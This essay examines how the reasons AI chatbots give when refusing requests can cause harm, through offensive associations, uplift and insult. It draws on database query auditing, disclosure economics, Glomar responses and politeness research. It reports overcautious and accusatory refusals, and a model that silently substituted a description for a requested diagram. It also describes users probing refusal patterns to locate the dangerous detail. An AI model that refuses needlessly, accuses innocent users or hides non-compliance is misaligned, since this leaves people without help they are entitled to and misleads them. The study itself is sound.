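# When explaining a refusal causes the harm the refusal was meant to avoid

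## How giving the reason for a refusal can do harm

Developers train AI chatbots and image generators to refuse requests that look dangerous, illegal or demeaning. Most research on these refusals is about which requests a model should refuse, and a smaller body of work is about what the model should tell the user when it does. A refusal here means any reply in which the model does not do what the user asked. Giving a reason for a refusal is courteous and usually helps, but it sometimes does harm that a plain "Sorry, I can't help with that" would not have done.

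Suppose a man planning an animal-themed birthday party asks an image generator for a picture of his friend, who is Black, in a monkey costume. The model declines and explains that the picture would repeat an old racist comparison between Black people and monkeys. The man had been thinking about the party, but now he connects the comparison with his friend, and he may wonder whether the model takes him for a racist. If the model had only offered to draw a lion costume, it would have spared him this, but he would also have missed a warning. He might then get the picture from another program and print it on the invitations, where his friend and the guests would see the comparison with his name under it.

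### The parts of a refusal

In this example, the model decided not to provide a picture, said that no picture was coming, and gave a reason. It could also have offered an alternative, such as the lion. The model could do some of these four things without doing the others.

A model can decline a request without saying so. In an example from *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), a blog post by the American research institute Ai2, a user asked the language model GPT-4 to draw a diagram of the human nervous system. GPT-4 wrote a description instead and did not mention that it had drawn nothing. A model can also say it is refusing and then comply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, includes an example of a reply that rules out any help with making a bomb and then calculates the volume the user asked for. Because what a model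 says it is doing can differ from what it does, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a classification of refusals by language models, sorts replies by what the model delivered and ignores what it claimed to be doing.

A reply can refuse without giving a reason, or give a reason without stating the refusal. If the model had answered the man only with a remark about the racist history of the comparison, he would have had to infer that no picture was coming. Li and colleagues also separate offering an alternative from carrying it out, since a user who is told "I could draw a lion instead" does not have a picture yet. The distinction between the reason and the rest of the reply seems to hold up in practice. After refining their definitions over three practice rounds, two of the researchers labelled 100 replies independently and agreed every time on what the model had done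 and what kind of reason it gave.

Offering an alternative can reveal the reason for a refusal even when the model doesn't state it. If the model declines to put a man's friend in a monkey costume but offers a lion costume instead, the man can tell that the monkey was the problem. If it offers to put a white friend in the monkey costume, he can tell that the problem was the combination of the costume and his friend's race.

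### Three harms

The costume example shows an *offensive association*, which is a demeaning link, often between a group and a stereotype, that a reply brings to mind. The harm depends on what the user already had in mind. The explanation tells him nothing new if he asked for the picture as a racist joke, but if he meant no such thing, the model has introduced the subject. The user may also be Black, or the friend may be reading over his shoulder, in which case the reply shows the comparison to someone it demeans.

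A reason can also provide *uplift*, meaning information that helps someone who wants to commit a harmful act. Suppose a man asks the model to help him carry out a long procedure. Most of the steps are routine, but one makes the whole procedure dangerous, and he does not know which. If the model names that step when it declines, he learns where to concentrate. Quoting the rule behind the refusal may be no safer, because, as OpenAI notes, detailed policies against revealing dangerous information "can themselves contain these information hazards". The amount of uplift depends on how hard the fact is to find elsewhere and on who reads it. Someone who had copied the procedure without knowing it was dangerous would take the same sentence as a safety warning.

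The last harm is *insult*, where the reason attributes a bad motive to the user. A woman asks how to get into her father's locked phone. He has died and she wants the photographs, but she doesn't think to say so. The model replies that it does not help people spy on their relatives. OpenAI gives a milder case, in which a user wants content that makes a competitor look bad and the model answers that it can't help with "spreading negative or false information". OpenAI marks this reply as a violation because it assumes, without any basis, that the user asked for something false.

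Even between people, a refusal can threaten what linguists call face, the self-image a person claims in conversation. The kind of reason given affects who takes the blame. Drawing on older work about how people account for their conduct, Li and colleagues point out that a speaker who pleads inability takes responsibility for the refusal, one who cites an outside rule passes it to whoever made the rule, and one who calls the request wrong places it with the person who asked. The user goes without help in each case, but only the last reason is a reproach. Even a reason of that kind can judge the act without judging the person. "People sometimes use this to spy on relatives" describes a risk, whereas "I won't help you spy on your father" is an accusation, and a painful one for this woman.

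These harms affect different people. An insult hurts the user, while an offensive association may hurt the user, the friend or anyone else who sees the reply. The victims of uplift are usually strangers who never see the conversation. Uplift also requires a malicious reader, whereas insults and offensive associations mostly hurt readers who meant well. A model could avoid much of this harm if it had information about who was asking, but a short request seldom provides it.

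### From a bare refusal to a full reason

Reasons differ in how much they spell out. The table applies four levels to the costume request, with replies constructed for the purpose.

| Level | What the model might write | What the user can tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | No picture is coming |
| Broad category | "I can't make images that could demean someone." | Someone might take offence |
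| Named rule | "I don't show people as animals that racists compare them to." | The trouble lies in this costume on this friend |
| Full causal reason | "Racists have long compared Black people to monkeys, and this picture of your friend would repeat that." | The comparison itself, and how it applies to the friend |

Refusals at the first two levels are vague, while those at the last two are specific, meaning they name the feature of the request, or the feared consequence, that led the model to decline. The levels describe the wording, and a user can infer more than the wording states. The costume request has only a few features that could have caused trouble, so a man who reads "could demean someone" may work out the rest in a few seconds. He would learn very little from the same phrase if his request were forty lines long.

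More detail in the reason for a refusal roughly means more harm when the risk is offensive associations, and often when the risk is uplift. But a detailed reason can be harmless if the details are the right ones, so developers can't simply settle on one level of detail. In one OpenAI example, a user demands a yes or no to whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5. In the February 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) gave "Sorry, I can't help with that" as the right reply. By October, the model reply also explained that either answer could disclose private information. This explanation tells the user why the model declined without revealing anything about the number.

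Insult differs from the other harms because a fuller reason can prevent it. "I can't assist with illegal activity" is vague, but it still implies that the woman with her father's phone is a criminal. The model could instead explain that it has no way to check whose phone it is, so it doesn't give unlocking steps to anyone. That explanation identifies the actual obstacle, the model's lack of information, and implies nothing about her character.

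### Vague reasons, false reasons, and "can't"

To spare the user an explanation, a model may give a vague reason, such as "I can't make that image," or a false one, such as "The image tool is down this afternoon" when the tool is working. The vague reason leaves a man who wants an image for a party short of information, but the false one will lead him to come back in the evening and try again. If he later finds out it was false, he has grounds to doubt every other explanation the model gives. OpenAI ranks refusing to answer above lying, whether by omission or by false statement.

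Saying nothing about a restriction can also mislead the user. In another of OpenAI's examples, the company that runs a service has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. If the model simply answers in kilometres, the answer is true, but OpenAI counts it as misleading because the user gets no sign of the conflict. In the recommended reply, the model says it can't answer in miles, then gives the distance in kilometres without explaining the company's instruction. A reason can therefore be vague and still be honest, as long as the user knows they did not get what they asked for.

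In a refusal, the word "can't" is somewhere between vague and false. A shop assistant who says "I can't give you a refund" is physically able to open the till, but nobody calls the statement a lie. CARLA, a language-teaching centre at the University of Minnesota, lists "I can't" and "I won't" together as direct refusals that express "negative ability or willingness". "Can't" is the gentler of the two. In the February 2025 edition, OpenAI preferred "Sorry, I can't do that" to "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that", and noted that the second might come off as judgmental. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verb, though, because much of the judgment comes from the phrase "content like that".

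Saying "can't" makes a refusal less clear. A shop assistant's customers know that tills open, but users of an AI model often don't know what it can do. Real inability is also common, since the model may have no access to a file or no way to draw. Li and colleagues therefore separate reasons that claim a lack of capability from reasons that cite the developer's rules. The difference matters in practice to the user, who needs a different tool if the model is unable to draw people, but only a different costume if a rule forbids this particular picture.

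### What the user loses when the model withholds the reason

Much of the case for giving reasons is that models misread requests. Ai2 gives the example "How to break into the car detailing business?", which a model might reject as a question about breaking into cars. If the refusal mentions car theft, the user can see the mistake and correct it in a sentence, whereas a refusal without a reason leaves her not knowing what went wrong. Giving the reason also insults her by implying that she is a thief, though in this case most people would probably still prefer to hear it.

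The same goes for obstacles that the user could remove. OpenAI imagines a user who sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. If the model says only "I can't answer that", he may assume that it doesn't discuss medicines. If it tells him that it can't read the label, he can type in the name. A reason also helps users rephrase a request. The man with the party can keep the theme, the friend and the invitations once he knows that only the costume is a problem. Without the reason, he may try a gorilla, then a chimpanzee, and recognize the racist comparison by himself only after three refusals. But a user with bad intentions can also use the reason to work out what to disguise when he rephrases.

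A person who does not know the grounds for a decision also has trouble contesting it. OpenAI publishes its rules partly to address this kind of problem, and says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". But a user cannot learn from a long public document which rule led the model to refuse her request, or whether the model applied it correctly. If the model helps someone else with the same request, an unexplained refusal gives her no evidence that she was treated unequally.

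People who are refused also have to decide whether to look elsewhere. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a user asked for warnings that say plainly when a request goes beyond what OpenAI can provide, so that people could take their research to another source. The user objected only to how late and how unclearly the limit was communicated, not to the limit itself or to the account suspension under discussion. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that someone can accept a refusal entirely and still need to know what kind of refusal it was.

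According to CARLA, the explanations that people attach to refusals also help to reassure the other person that the refuser still approves of them. A refusal without an explanation can insult a user even if it doesn't accuse him of anything, because he may supply his own reason, possibly one less flattering than the truth.

It is still unclear what the model should have written to the man planning the party. The full reason would have exposed him to the comparison and might have saved his friend from it. A bare refusal would have done neither. Suggesting a lion costume, with a few words about avoiding an image that could hurt someone, might have done a little of both. The model has to choose among these without knowing what he has in mind, and Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Let Them Down Easy!* that developers should work on crafting thoughtful refusals rather than on detecting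 intent. To decide whether stating the reason would do more harm than leaving it out, the model therefore has to consider everyone who might plausibly send the same request: what they already know, what they could do with the reason, and what they would do without it.

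## What a refusal reveals: formal results and legal practice

Even when a model refuses without giving a reason, the user can learn something from the refusal itself. Computer scientists worked out how this happens in databases, where a program sometimes has to refuse to answer a query. Lawyers had encountered the problem earlier, in a dispute over whether a spy agency may decline to say if it holds a file.

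### How a denial gives away the data

A hospital might let researchers ask for totals or maximums over groups of patients while keeping each patient's figure secret. But a researcher who has the total for ten patients and the total for nine of them can subtract to find the tenth patient's figure. One defence is *query auditing*, in which a program called the auditor compares each new question with the earlier questions and answers, and denies it if a truthful answer would let the user work out any patient's figure.

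Suppose three patients have the figures x1, x2 and x3. A user asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor answers 9. The user then asks for the larger of x1 and x2. If the answer is 9, the auditor can safely give it, because the user learns that x1 or x2 is 9 but not which. If the answer is 7, giving it would reveal that x3 is 9, so the auditor denies the question. But a user who follows the same reasoning knows that the auditor denies this question only when x1 and x2 are both below 9, which means x3 is 9. The denial therefore reveals the figure the auditor was protecting and withholds only the 7, which the user couldn't have matched to either patient.

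Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* give an example with a worse result. The auditor reveals that three values add up to 15, then refuses to give the largest. Any maximum above 5 would have left many possibilities open, so the refusal reveals that all three values are 5. In another example, the values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must prevent anyone from determining any value to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, so the user infers that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. It then answers that the second and third add up to 50. That rules out a second value close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50. An auditor that doesn't keep track of its own denials will not detect that this answer gives the values away.

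*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed an auditor that decides whether to deny a question without looking at the secret data. It uses only the past questions, the past answers and the new question. The user has all of these too, so he could run the same check and predict the denial, and he learns nothing about the data from it. In the example with the 9, the auditor checks whether any figures consistent with the first answer would make the second answer dangerous. Those in which x3 alone is 9 would, so it denies the question whatever the real figures are.

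The new auditor denies more questions. If each patient is equally likely to have the highest figure, and there are no ties, the old auditor denies the second question one time in three, while the new auditor always denies it. So two times in three the user loses an answer that would have exposed nobody. Refusing questions also has practical problems, and *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) mentions the burden of tracking past queries and the risk that users pool their answers. Detecting malicious combinations of queries is NP-hard, according to *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019), which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The wish to do without auditing helped motivate differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers.

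With a chatbot, the secret data is any information the model has and the user lacks, such as which step makes a long procedure dangerous. If the model declines only when the user asks about the right step, it confirms the user's guess. Safe completion, in which an OpenAI model gives the safe part of an answer and leaves out the rest, has the same weakness if the model omits only the dangerous step. A model that declined to discuss any step of such procedures would confirm nothing, but it would also refuse to help students and safety officers.

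The same idea shows why the explanation in OpenAI's phone-number example is safe to give. The model should decline no matter what the number is, so its explanation depends only on the question, which the user already knows.

### How much a reader learns

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can put numbers on what a refusal gives away. Let H be some hypothesis that the user is unsure about. Then:

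posterior odds = prior odds × [P(refuse | H) / P(refuse | not H)] × [P(reason | refuse, H) / P(reason | refuse, not H)]

Here P(refuse | H) is the probability that the model refuses if H is true, and P(reason | refuse, H) is the probability that it gives a particular reason if it has refused and H is true.

Suppose a man has copied a procedure from a website and thinks it is as likely as not to produce a poisonous gas, so his prior odds are 1 to 1. The model refuses to help with 90% of procedures that produce such a gas and, because it is overcautious, with 30% of those that don't. The refusal multiplies his odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3, and raises his belief that the procedure produces the gas from 50% to 75%. The model then gives poisonous gas as its reason for refusing. It gives this reason in 80% of its refusals when the procedure produces such a gas and in 10% when it doesn't. The explanation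 therefore multiplies his odds by 0.8/0.1, or 8, to 24 to 1, and raises his belief to 96%.

Leaving out the reason removes only the last factor, so he stays at 75%. To remove the effect of the refusal as well, the model would have to refuse harmless procedures as often as dangerous ones, turning down 90 in every 100 instead of 30. A simulatable auditor also has to refuse more often to keep its refusals from revealing anything.

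Vague wording doesn't protect anything if the model reserves it for dangerous cases. A developer who wants to give nothing away might train the model to use a bare refusal for dangerous procedures and to explain itself elsewhere. Suppose the model then writes "Sorry, I can't help with that" in 80% of its refusals when H is true and in 10% when H is false. The ratio is 8, as before, and the bare refusal raises the man's probability for H to 96%, just as the explanation did. He doesn't learn what the danger is, which may matter a great deal, but he learns that there is one. The wording carries no information about H only if the model uses it equally often whether H is true or false.

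These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on what the reader believed beforehand.

| Belief in H before asking | After the refusal | After the reason as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 20% |
| 50% | 75% | 96% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.5% |

A reader who had hardly considered the possibility ends up thinking it about 20% likely, which might make a careful person stop and a malicious one look closer. A reader who was already nearly sure learns little. The calculation also assumes that the user knows how often the model refuses and explains. Someone asking for the first time can only guess roughly at these rates, while a persistent user can estimate them by sending requests they already know to be dangerous or harmless.

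### True information that does harm

A refusal can do harm without changing anyone's beliefs. The man who wanted a picture of his friend in a monkey costume may have known about the racist comparison for years but not had it in mind. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, provides terms for such cases. It defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The obvious kind is a *data hazard*, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* needs no such detail, because a capable person who hears the general idea, or merely learns that something is possible, can work out the rest.

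The kind of information hazard that matters most for refusals is the *attention hazard*, in which pointing to an idea increases the risk even though the idea is already public. Bostrom points out that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and has to find out which would work best. If a country concentrates its public discussion on defending against viruses, it suggests to its enemies that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. The public availability of the details is therefore a weak defence of a detailed refusal, because the reader may have needed only to learn which details mattered.

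Concealment can also draw attention to an idea, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. The calculation about bare refusals applies here too, except that the adversary now also puts more work into the subject.

Two of Bostrom's other categories fit the costume request better. An *evocation hazard* comes from the manner of telling, since a vivid description can stir up feelings that a dry one would not. A model that has to mention the racist comparison can therefore do less damage by being brief. A *recognition hazard* arises when several people know something and get along by not acknowledging it. In Bostrom's example, one of two gentlemen in a small room breaks wind, and both know it. One can remark that the room is rather warm,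 which gives the other an excuse to open the window. If the man and his friend both know the old insult and have never needed to discuss it, the offer of a lion costume works like the remark about the heat, while a full explanation forces them to acknowledge the insult.

Insults mostly fall outside this typology because Bostrom considers only true information, and a reply that accuses a grieving daughter of spying on her father is false. He also doesn't try to estimate how common or serious the hazards are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness. The typology can help a developer notice that stating a reason is risky, but it can't determine whether the model should leave the reason out.

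### When silence counts as the worst case

Economists have studied what an audience infers from silence. In a simple example, ten sellers have products with qualities from 1 to 10, one of each. A seller can prove his product's quality at no cost or stay silent, but he can't lie. If everyone stays silent, buyers pay for the average quality, 5.5, so the sellers with 6 or more speak up to get a better price. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 5 and pay for an average of 3, so the sellers with 4 and 5 speak up too. The average falls to 2, and the seller with 3 speaks up, followed by the seller with 2. Only the seller with 1 is still silent, so buyers assume that any silent seller has the worst product.

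Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers will expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product, and Sanford Grossman published a similar argument in the same year. This suggests that when a chatbot explains some of its refusals, users may think worse of the ones it leaves unexplained. Suppose a model explains itself whenever its reason is innocent, for instance when it can't read the label on a photographed pill bottle. A user who then gets an unexplained refusal may conclude that the reason was not innocent, and that the model takes her for a criminal.

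Companies often withhold information, so some part of the argument must often fail. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, looked for reasons why managers withhold information that would cost the firm nothing to release. The best-known explanation in his 1985 paper, *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

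Suppose ten more sellers, with an average quality of 5.5, have never had their products tested and so have nothing to disclose. Buyers can't tell them apart from tested sellers with qualities 1 to 4 who stay silent. The 14 silent sellers have an average quality of about 4.6, so buyers pay 4.6 when a seller is silent. A tested seller with a 4 then has no reason to disclose, though one with a 5 still does. Buyers still treat silence as mildly bad news, but they no longer assume the worst. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, discusses Dye's condition alongside an earlier one by Robert Verrecchia, in which disclosure itself has a cost. A silent seller may then have a decent product whose quality isn't worth the cost of proving.

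Both conditions can hold for a chatbot. Sometimes a separate filter blocks the reply, so the model has no explanation to give. Sometimes the explanation would do harm, which is a cost in Verrecchia's sense. But users will interpret silence this way only if they believe such cases are common, and a developer can't make them common by rewording only the dangerous refusals. The developer would also have to leave some refusals with innocent reasons unexplained, depriving those users of a useful explanation so that the dangerous refusals don't stand out. The theory also assumes an audience that thinks several steps ahead, but a person planning a party may take "Sorry, I can't help with that" at face value.

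### "Neither confirm nor deny"

The National Archives' *"Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Before the Glomar Explorer* recounts how the CIA tried in the early 1970s to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from 16,500 feet down in the Pacific, using a commercial ship, the *Glomar Explorer*. The press reported the story in 1975, and later reported that the CIA had tried to keep it out of the news. The journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi requested the agency's records of those efforts under the Freedom of Information Act, the American law that gives the public access to government records. An ordinary refusal, such as "we have these records but they are secret", would have confirmed the CIA's interest in the ship. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny its involvement, and American lawyers have since called this kind of reply a *Glomar response*.

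A Glomar response works only if the agency also uses it when it has no records. The Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986), which gives guidance on requests for investigation files about named people, gives the example of an agency that answers nine such requests with "no records". If the agency then refuses to confirm or deny that it has records for the tenth, it has disclosed that the tenth person has a file.

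British public authorities may go further. *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, guidance from the country's information regulator, the ICO, lets an authority give this reply when it holds nothing, and even before it has checked. This is very close to simulatable auditing, since the authority decides from the wording of the request without consulting the files. In one case, someone asked the Department for Education about complaints against Dominic Cummings, a former adviser there. Confirming or denying that it held any would have revealed whether people had complained about him, which is personal information. Such a reply is easier to justify when the request is narrow. According to the ICO, confirming that a regulator holds complaints about banks reveals almost nothing, but confirming that it holds complaints about one branch from the past month might cause harm.

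The American guidance of 1986 requires agencies to search their files before giving a Glomar response. They must check whether the person has died, whether the government has already acknowledged the investigation, and whether the public interest outweighs the person's privacy. The agency is therefore like an auditor in the database example that looks at the data before deciding whether to answer, and its refusals reveal a little information. Someone who gets a Glomar response can infer that the agency found no misconduct serious enough to require disclosure. The agency could avoid revealing this only by keeping serious misconduct secret too.

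An agency could easily abuse a reply that commits it to nothing, and the Phillippi case produced the main American safeguard. The trial judge had ruled for the CIA after reading two sealed statements that Phillippi never saw. The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976). Before a judge could turn to secret material, the CIA had to explain publicly, "in as much detail as is possible", why it could neither confirm nor deny, and Phillippi had to have a chance to challenge the explanation. One judge dissented, arguing that a statute already exempted the CIA from disclosing such things and that forcing an agency to explain its silence could reveal part of what the silence protects. The D.C. Circuit's later *Phillippi v. CIA* records that the new Carter administration dropped the government's position and in May 1977 acknowledged the CIA's responsibility.

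Courts also reject a "neither confirm nor deny" reply when the government itself has already disclosed the secret. Press reports, however widespread, are not enough. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) reports that the CIA lost a case over drone-strike records because it had acknowledged having them. In Britain, Privacy International (2018) challenged police forces that would neither confirm nor deny holding records about IMSI catchers, devices that identify nearby mobile phones. The regulator rejected the police's reply for legislation, codes of practice and marketing material, but upheld it for purchase contracts and internal policy guidance.

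Guidance that stood for more than twenty-five years also let American agencies go beyond vague answers. An agency whose only matching records fell under certain statutory exclusions could tell the requester that "there exist no records responsive to your FOIA request". A requester who is told this will probably give up, because the reply, unlike a Glomar response, doesn't show that there is anything to contest. The Department of Justice later re-examined the practice, citing transparency and accountability.

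### Closed accounts and suspicion reports

Banks have to report customers they suspect of laundering money. In Britain, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence, known as *tipping off*, for bank staff to reveal such a report if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. A customer who hears about the report can move the money before the police arrive. But the bank may also want to close the account, which the customer will notice.

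For a long time, British banks could close accounts with little explanation, which kept their silence ambiguous in Dye's sense. New rules apply to contracts from 28 April 2026. A bank that ends an open-ended contract must give at least 90 days' notice and reasons "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the decision, according to DLA Piper's *Payment services and payment accounts* (2025). In *Payment service contract termination rule changes*, HM Treasury promises banks limited freedom to withhold a tailored reason when giving one would conflict with other legal duties. Mondaq's *A new regulation to restrict debanking* lists further exceptions from the draft rules, such as when a customer fails to supply identity documents or immigration law requires the closure.

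These rules help most customers but make the remaining unexplained closures more revealing. Suppose a bank closes 1,000 accounts a year, 50 of them on suspicion of crime. If it never explains a closure, a customer whose account is closed can infer only a 5% chance that the bank suspects him. If it explains every closure except those 50 and another 50 under unrelated exceptions, a customer who gets no explanation can infer a 50% chance. He can probably estimate the chance more accurately, since he knows whether the bank has been asking for his passport.

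The law limits abuse mainly by ensuring that someone other than the customer can learn the bank's grounds. The suspicion report goes to the authorities, who can judge whether the suspicion has any basis. The exemption for suspected serious crime also has a threshold. Financial Institutions News reports that the Treasury set it at "reasonable grounds to suspect" after first proposing the stricter "reasonable belief". In ordinary closures, the bank must tell customers about any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes with financial firms.

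### Where a chatbot differs

Someone outside the CIA or a bank could eventually examine its reasons. A person who gets a bare refusal from a chatbot usually has no judge or ombudsman to turn to. The developer could record the specific reason privately and let staff review complaints, but it would be checking its own work. An outside reviewer would be closer to the legal model, though no court could hear a case for every refused picture.

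Consistency is also harder for a chatbot than for a public authority, which can write down a policy for one type of record and apply it to the few requests that arrive. A chatbot answers anonymous strangers within seconds, and anyone can send the same request twenty times, changing one detail each time. By comparing which versions get answered, they can find the detail that matters even if every refusal has identical wording. A model's replies vary somewhat between attempts, which makes the pattern harder to see, but repetition averages out the variation. Users can also share their results, as they did when ChatGPT would not write certain people's names.

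The biggest difference between the legal cases and a model's refusals is what the silence protects. A Glomar response hides whether a record exists, and a bank hides whether a report exists. A refusal meant to prevent uplift sometimes protects a fact too, when the user doesn't know which step is dangerous and has no easy way to find out. Offensive associations are not secrets, and a model that said it could "neither confirm nor deny" that a monkey costume would be racist would raise the subject by saying so. Cases where the explanation would insult the user are even less like the legal ones. The woman locked out of her father's phone poses no threat to an investigation, and refusing everyone without explanation, to guard against people who do, would leave her guessing what the model thinks of her.

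## Why a stated reason can offend: research on language and stereotypes

A sentence can insult a reader or raise an offensive association without revealing a secret. Both harms depend on how the reader interprets the sentence and what it brings to mind, which linguists and psychologists have studied for decades. In their studies, participants wrote replies to imaginary bosses, pressed keys in response to pairs of words, and tried not to think about white bears. None of these studies tested reactions to a chatbot, so applying them to one takes some guesswork.

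### Two ways a refusal threatens face

The idea of face, the self-image a person claims, comes from essays that the sociologist Erving Goffman collected in 1967. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided it into *positive face*, the wish to be approved of, and *negative face*, the wish to act without interference. An act that endangers either one is a *face-threatening act*.

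Refusing to help the woman who wants the photographs on her late father's phone blocks her plan and suggests that her request, which she thought was reasonable, was not. An error message would also block her plan, but few people would feel judged by it. A chatbot writes like a person, so she may well feel judged by its refusal.

Softening a refusal has drawbacks of its own. According to the theory as Li and colleagues summarise it, speakers who apologise or explain themselves protect the other person but lose some face themselves, while speakers who suggest an alternative impose on the other person's freedom. So even when the model offers a lion costume, it imposes slightly on the man, who had chosen a monkey for his party.

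### How people say no

Much of the research on refusals uses a list of ways to refuse that Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz drew up in 1990. They had asked Japanese and American speakers of English to write replies to imagined requests, invitations, offers and suggestions. The list, reprinted in Reichl's *Refusals in Early Modern English drama texts* (2018), includes regret ("I'm sorry"), a wish ("I wish I could help you"), an excuse ("I have a headache") and an alternative ("Why don't you ask someone else?").

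Americans typically turned down a request by expressing regret and giving an excuse. According to CARLA's *British Refusals*, over half of British refusals also include both, and the reason usually has to be concrete. Someone who can't give a colleague a lift might explain that she isn't going straight home, and perhaps why not. By this standard, "Sorry, I can't help with that" is rather curt.

A refusal can be indirect without being polite. Beebe and her colleagues sorted refusals into direct and indirect ones, and their indirect group includes "Who do you think you are?" and a waitress telling lingering customers that she can't make a living from people who only order coffee. The leading theory at the time treated indirectness as more polite. Reichl, who studied refusals in English comedies from 1560 to 1599 and from 1720 to 1760, also sorted them by the attitude they convey. She counts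 "I would if I had the money" as favourable, a plain excuse as neutral and sarcasm as hostile, though she warns that the attitude doesn't determine the effect on the listener. A developer therefore can't make a model polite just by making it less direct, since a reply like "Perhaps we could talk about something kinder" scolds the user without ever stating a refusal.

In research on social rejection, *Knowing versus Doing* (2026) suggests that people can soften a rejection by leaving out the customary apology and using warmth, sincere alternatives and more words. Freedman, Williams and Beer, in *Softening the Blow of Social Exclusion*, argue that a clear, explicit no is better for both sides than an ambiguous answer or silence. Both works are about excluding people, which usually hurts more than declining a task. Freedman and her colleagues also offered their idea as a theory for others to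 test.

### Who gets the blame

Blame falls differently depending on whether a refusal cites inability, policy or ethics. This idea goes back to 1968 work by the sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman on how people account for awkward conduct, and to the psychologist Bernard Weiner's later work on how people assign responsibility. The table shows three invented refusals of the woman's request for help with her father's phone.

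| Kind of reason | What the model might write | Who answers for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | "I have no way to tell whose phone this is, so I can't help unlock it." | The model, which lacks the information |
| Policy | "The rules I work under don't let me give unlocking steps." | The company that wrote the rules |
| Ethics | "It's wrong to go through a relative's phone without permission." | The woman, for asking |

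People aren't always blamed for refusals they are responsible for. Weiner and his colleagues found in 1987 that an excuse worked well if the speaker could not have controlled the obstacle. A broken leg worked as well as a broken-down car, even though the injury is a fact about the speaker. "I didn't want to go" was the kind of bad reason that makes people angry. Citing an inability therefore does the speaker little harm, provided that the listener believes it.

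People seem to choose their reasons accordingly. Fang and Zhao (2026), in *A closer look at explanations in refusals*, asked 100 Chinese university students to write replies to eight imagined requests, such as a boss who wants overtime or a stranger who wants to borrow a phone. The students gave 777 explanations. About 64% were about something beyond the student's control, 19% were about the student's own choice, and 17% were too vague to classify, such as "I'm busy". Students often told friends and classmates about their own limitations, but with strangers and neighbours they mostly blamed outside circumstances.

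All 25 of the students' appeals to rights or rules, such as a labour law against overtime, counted as reasons outside their control. A chatbot's policy is less convincing as an outside constraint because the company that wrote it usually made the chatbot too. A user who sees the company and the chatbot as one party may read "our policy doesn't allow this" as "we don't want to".

The students hardly ever gave a reason that reflected on the person asking. Eleven explanations mentioned a risk, such as the danger of lending out a phone, and five mentioned the relationship, such as not knowing the stranger, which together make up 2% of the total. Telling the boss about the labour law was the closest the students came to calling a request wrong. However, they were declining ordinary favours, which gave them little to condemn, while Li and colleagues, who found that models mostly gave ethical reasons,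 had sent the models harmful requests. Even so, when a model gives a user an ethical reason for refusing an innocent request, it is a kind of refusal that people rarely give each other over a favour.

### What the user infers

A reason can imply an accusation against the user without mentioning them. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners assume a speaker is trying to cooperate, which includes being relevant. If a remark seems irrelevant, they look for an unstated meaning that would make it relevant. Grice called such a meaning an *implicature*.

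Suppose a landlord turns down a prospective tenant and adds, "We've had trouble with drug dealers." The remark may be true, and it isn't about the tenant. But it would be relevant only if the tenant might be a dealer, so he takes it as an accusation. Similarly, if the model tells the woman that accessing someone's phone without consent can be a crime, that is a fact about the law, but she can only make sense of being told it by supposing that the crime has something to do with her.

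A slur or stereotype works similarly. "I can't make images that compare Black people to monkeys" answers the man's request only if he asked for such a comparison, but he asked for a party costume. To accept the explanation, he would have to accept the model's description of the picture in place of his own.

A stated reason implies less about the user when it clearly applies to everyone. A landlord who asks every tenant for references accuses nobody, and neither does a model that refuses to give anyone unlocking steps. Users who have seen the same explanation many times may also stop taking it personally.

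Expressing concern can also imply an accusation. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and recommended a mental health professional in case the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues point out that responding this way treats the request as a sign of illness and can be as judgmental as open criticism. A user who has such thoughts might need the advice, but a crime novelist would probably resent it.

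The model could try to repair the damage by adding, "I'm not suggesting that you would do this." Grice allowed that a speaker can cancel an implicature in this way. But listeners expect the denial to be relevant too, and people don't usually deny something unless it has crossed somebody's mind.

### How a denial brings an idea to mind

Denying an idea requires mentioning it. *There was not, they did not* (2017), a study of how negation affects memory, describes earlier experiments in which the words "not sharp" affected people's recognition of a related word, "piercing", much as "sharp" did. In other experiments, people told to ignore an object turned their attention to it about as much as people told to look at it. When a model writes that it doesn't think the man's friend resembles a monkey, it still mentions the two together.

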